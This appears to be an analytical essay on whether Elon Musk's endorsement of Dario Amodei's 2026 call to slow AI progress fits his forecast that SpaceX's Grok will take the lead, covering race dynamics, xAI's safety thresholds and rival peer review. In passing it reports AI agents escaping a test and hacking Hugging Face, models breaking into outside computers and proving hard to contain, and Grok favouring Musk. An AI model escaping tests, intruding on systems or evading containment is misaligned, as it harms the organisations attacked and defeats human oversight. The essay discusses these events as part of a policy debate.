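It fits badly. On 12 September 2026, Musk endorsed a call to slow the rate at which AI companies make their models more capable. Twelve days later, he predicted that SpaceX would take the lead by accelerating. He could hold both views if he wanted only the leading companies to slow down, or if he thought the world would be safer with SpaceX in the lead. He has argued something like the second, but there is little evidence that SpaceX is more careful than OpenAI or Anthropic, and some evidence that it is less careful.

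### What Musk agreed with

The call to slow AI down came from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the industry had to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that in July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

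He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model behave as intended, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the basic reasoning: safety work takes time, and developers who don't have enough of it at one stage can't make the next stage safe. This holds even if AI systems do most of the safety work. Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and proposed three steps:

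1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. His title echoed a July letter in which employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories said the world might need "the option to buy time". Reece (2026) quoted the letter on his blog.

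Altman agreed in a reply on X the same day and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Musk's full reply was "Dario is right," according to Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*. Musk didn't say which of the steps he supported or promise anything on SpaceX's behalf. News reports read more into his reply. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, wrote that three chief executives were calling for a global slowdown.

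Supporting a slowdown was easy that week, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had just quit the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. It became harder on 14 September, when Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy". The same day, Musk was telling users on X that Grok 5 might surpass every existing model. Three days later, Grech (2026) noted in *Dario Is Right* that neither Musk nor Altman had defended a slowdown since Trump's attack.

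SpaceX made a formal commitment on 29 September, when xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The one-page document calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord partly covers Amodei's first step, but it is hardly an agreement to slow down, since Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

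### Can SpaceX catch up while AI slows down?

Musk's forecast conflicts with Amodei's wish to slow AI progress. In Musk's terms, slowing progress requires a negative second derivative for the industry, while his forecast requires a strongly positive one for SpaceX.

But Amodei was worried about the frontier, and SpaceX was well behind it. If Grok had matched GPT-6 Astra in December, it would have added little to what AI could already do, although one more company would have had to keep those abilities safe. Musk's first forecast is therefore compatible with slowing AI down. His second is much harder to reconcile, because SpaceX can only take the lead by releasing a model better than any other public one.

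SpaceX could take the lead more easily if its rivals slowed down and it didn't. If the best rival score on the Intelligence Index rose by one point a month instead of two, Grok would need to gain 4.7 points a month to lead by 24 March, down from 5.7. But at its earlier pace of three points a month, Grok would have reached only 53 by then, four points short of Astra, even if OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped improving on the day Musk posted.

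The effect on SpaceX also depends on how AI is slowed down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require companies to use fixed shares of their computing power for outside customers and safety research, leaving the rest for making models more capable. If the customers' share were 100%, this would amount to a pause. Since Musk expects to use only about a tenth of SpaceX's computing power to train Grok, a strict rule might restrict him less than his rivals. But it would make it harder for SpaceX to catch up by moving chips from customers to research.

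### Musk's reasons for building it anyway

In August 2026 Musk told Cursor's staff that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that this was why SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, cites a report in The Information for the remarks. Musk had given a reason to trust his own AI when he launched xAI in July 2023. Reuters reported at the time that he wanted a "maximally curious" AI, which he thought would favour humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting.

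Together, these remarks suggest an argument with three premises:

1. Somebody will build AI that humans can't control, whatever SpaceX does.
2. The company that builds it first can shape how it behaves.
3. SpaceX would shape it better than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts part of the first premise. He calls a halt infeasible and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This second claim is a reason for American companies to stay ahead of China, but it gives SpaceX no reason to overtake Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already ahead of every Chinese company on the Intelligence Index.

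The premise can also make itself true. Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. On an invented scale, a company gets 3 if both slow down, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. If *p* is the chance that the other company slows down, the average results are

slowing down = 3*p*

racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1

Slowing down is the better choice if *p* is above one half. A company that expects the other to race will race too, although both would be better off if neither did. Here, Musk's endorsement gave his rivals a reason to slow down, and his forecast weakened it. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the other company did. A public endorsement would then change nothing, and the companies would need an enforceable agreement.

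Landymore disputes the second premise. He argues that if AI is bound to escape human control, it makes no difference who builds it first, just as there would be no point in building the biggest bomb before an inevitable nuclear war. Musk has a reasonable reply, which is that an AI nobody can control might still keep the aims its developers gave it, as children keep much of their upbringing after their parents lose control of them. But nobody could correct a mistake in those aims later, so the developers would need to train the AI with great care, and a company trying to lead in six months has less time for this.

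In a less dramatic version of the second premise, the leading company sets an example. Amodei says Anthropic is trying to do this, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Recent leads have lasted little more than three months at best, so a leader has little time to change the industry's habits.

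Musk needs the third premise most, because without it he has no reason to prefer SpaceX to the current leaders. Yet Landymore points out that in August Musk didn't clearly claim that his company could be trusted more than others. The best evidence he could offer is his rivals' record. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings, and that months later the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

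This is weaker evidence about SpaceX than it seems, because Grok is less capable than its rivals' best models and so has had less opportunity to do that kind of damage. Grok has also failed in other ways. Landymore lists racist posts, an episode in which Grok called itself an incarnation of Adolf Hitler, and a suspicious tendency to praise and favour Musk. These were failures to shape a model's character, which Musk's argument relies on SpaceX to do well.

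### How careful is SpaceX?

In August 2025 xAI published a risk management framework with numerical limits. A model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure.

These limits are loose. If each rewording of a dangerous question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, but people who want dangerous information do try again. The limit on lying is even looser, although dishonesty is one of the main ways a model could escape control.

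The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter that Musk signed calling for a pause, gave xAI a D in its December 2025 AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. The grades predate xAI's merger with SpaceX, so they may not reflect its current practice.

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.7 with what it called its "best-calibrated safeguards to date". Calibration matters because a safeguard can fail by allowing harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. If one biology question in a thousand is malicious, a filter that catches 99% of those but also refuses 2% of the harmless ones would turn away about 20 honest users for every malicious one. A company can easily trade safety against helpfulness by changing how often its model refuses, but improving both at once takes skill.

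Deutscher reported that SpaceX also said Grok 4.7 had set records on LatchBio and HackerBench, which test whether a model blocks malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity. If the results hold up, they are an improvement, because misuse by people is a serious danger. But they show little about what Grok does on its own initiative. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to, and the danger Musk described to Cursor's staff was AI beyond human control.

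### Rivals as reviewers

In an interview that The Economist published on 23 July 2026, Musk proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and give each other a week or two to examine new models before release. The government would step in only if a company flagged a problem that the developer wasn't addressing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports that Musk wanted this to start immediately and doubted that officials had the technical knowledge to judge a model.

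One advantage of the proposal is that rivals employ many of the people best able to find a model's faults and have a strong incentive to look for them. Another is that it could start without a new law, which matters if governments are as slow as Amodei suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

But rivals are also poor judges, because a company could exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor's launch, or overlook one in the hope of getting the same favour back. SpaceX would also gain more from the exchange, since it would see the best models in the world a week or two early, while Anthropic and OpenAI would see one that trails their own.

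The review would also come too late to prevent some accidents. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which a check on finished models before release wouldn't cover. Amodei's embedded evaluators would cover it, because they would examine how a company trains its models as well as the results.

SpaceX could have joined the Frontier Model Forum, through which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon share information about threats and vulnerabilities, though not their unreleased models. In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that xAI wasn't a member. If SpaceX followed Musk's proposal and gave its rivals two weeks with its next model before releasing it, it would have to hand the model over by 10 December to meet the first deadline.

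### Pauses and hidden models

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Musk made his forecast on its fifth day. The pause did little to help SpaceX catch up, since the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index normally rises only about 0.4 points in eleven days.

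Rivals that hold back finished models could help him much more. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their companies could release these models safely, and some staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

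SpaceX could then have the best public model while another company has a better unreleased one. Suppose the best public model scores 63, its developer has an unreleased model that would score 75, and Grok 5 comes out with 65. Grok would rank first among released models, so Musk would have met a test based on them. The other company would still be ten points ahead, and it could use its unreleased model to help build the next one. Amodei asked for slower progress in capability, but holding back a release only makes public progress look slower.

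A public lead for SpaceX could also push its rivals to release the models they are holding back. Investors were considering very large investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, Basu reports, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that has a better model in reserve and is losing customers to Grok would be tempted to shorten its safety tests. Altman at least recognised this danger when he said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

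Musk's rivals have also acted in ways that fit poorly with their words. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, and the best score on Epoch's scale rose faster that autumn than it had over the previous two years. Amodei had warned that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan, and in November he proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators by then, so it had taken on a burden as a result of his endorsement, while SpaceX had not yet taken one on as a result of Musk's.

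### Could another strong competitor make AI safer?

Competition can reward caution, an effect Amodei calls a "Race to the Top." He gives an example from hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. SpaceX advertised safeguards in the opening paragraph of its Grok 4.7 launch announcement, which suggests that it thinks customers care about safety.

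Another contender would also leave the current leaders with less power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself, and especially to trusting Amodei to do it while his company is winning the race. Someone who shares that worry might welcome a Grok as good as Fable. But this argument supports SpaceX matching its rivals, and weakens if SpaceX pulls ahead. Musk is already the richest person in the world, owns a major social network and rents Anthropic much of the computing power it uses. Power would be more concentrated if he also had the best AI.

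More competitors also make a slowdown harder to coordinate. If each company has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, an agreement between two companies holds 81% of the time, and one between three holds 73%. Embedded evaluators would improve those odds, because a company is more likely to hold back if it can check that the others are doing the same.
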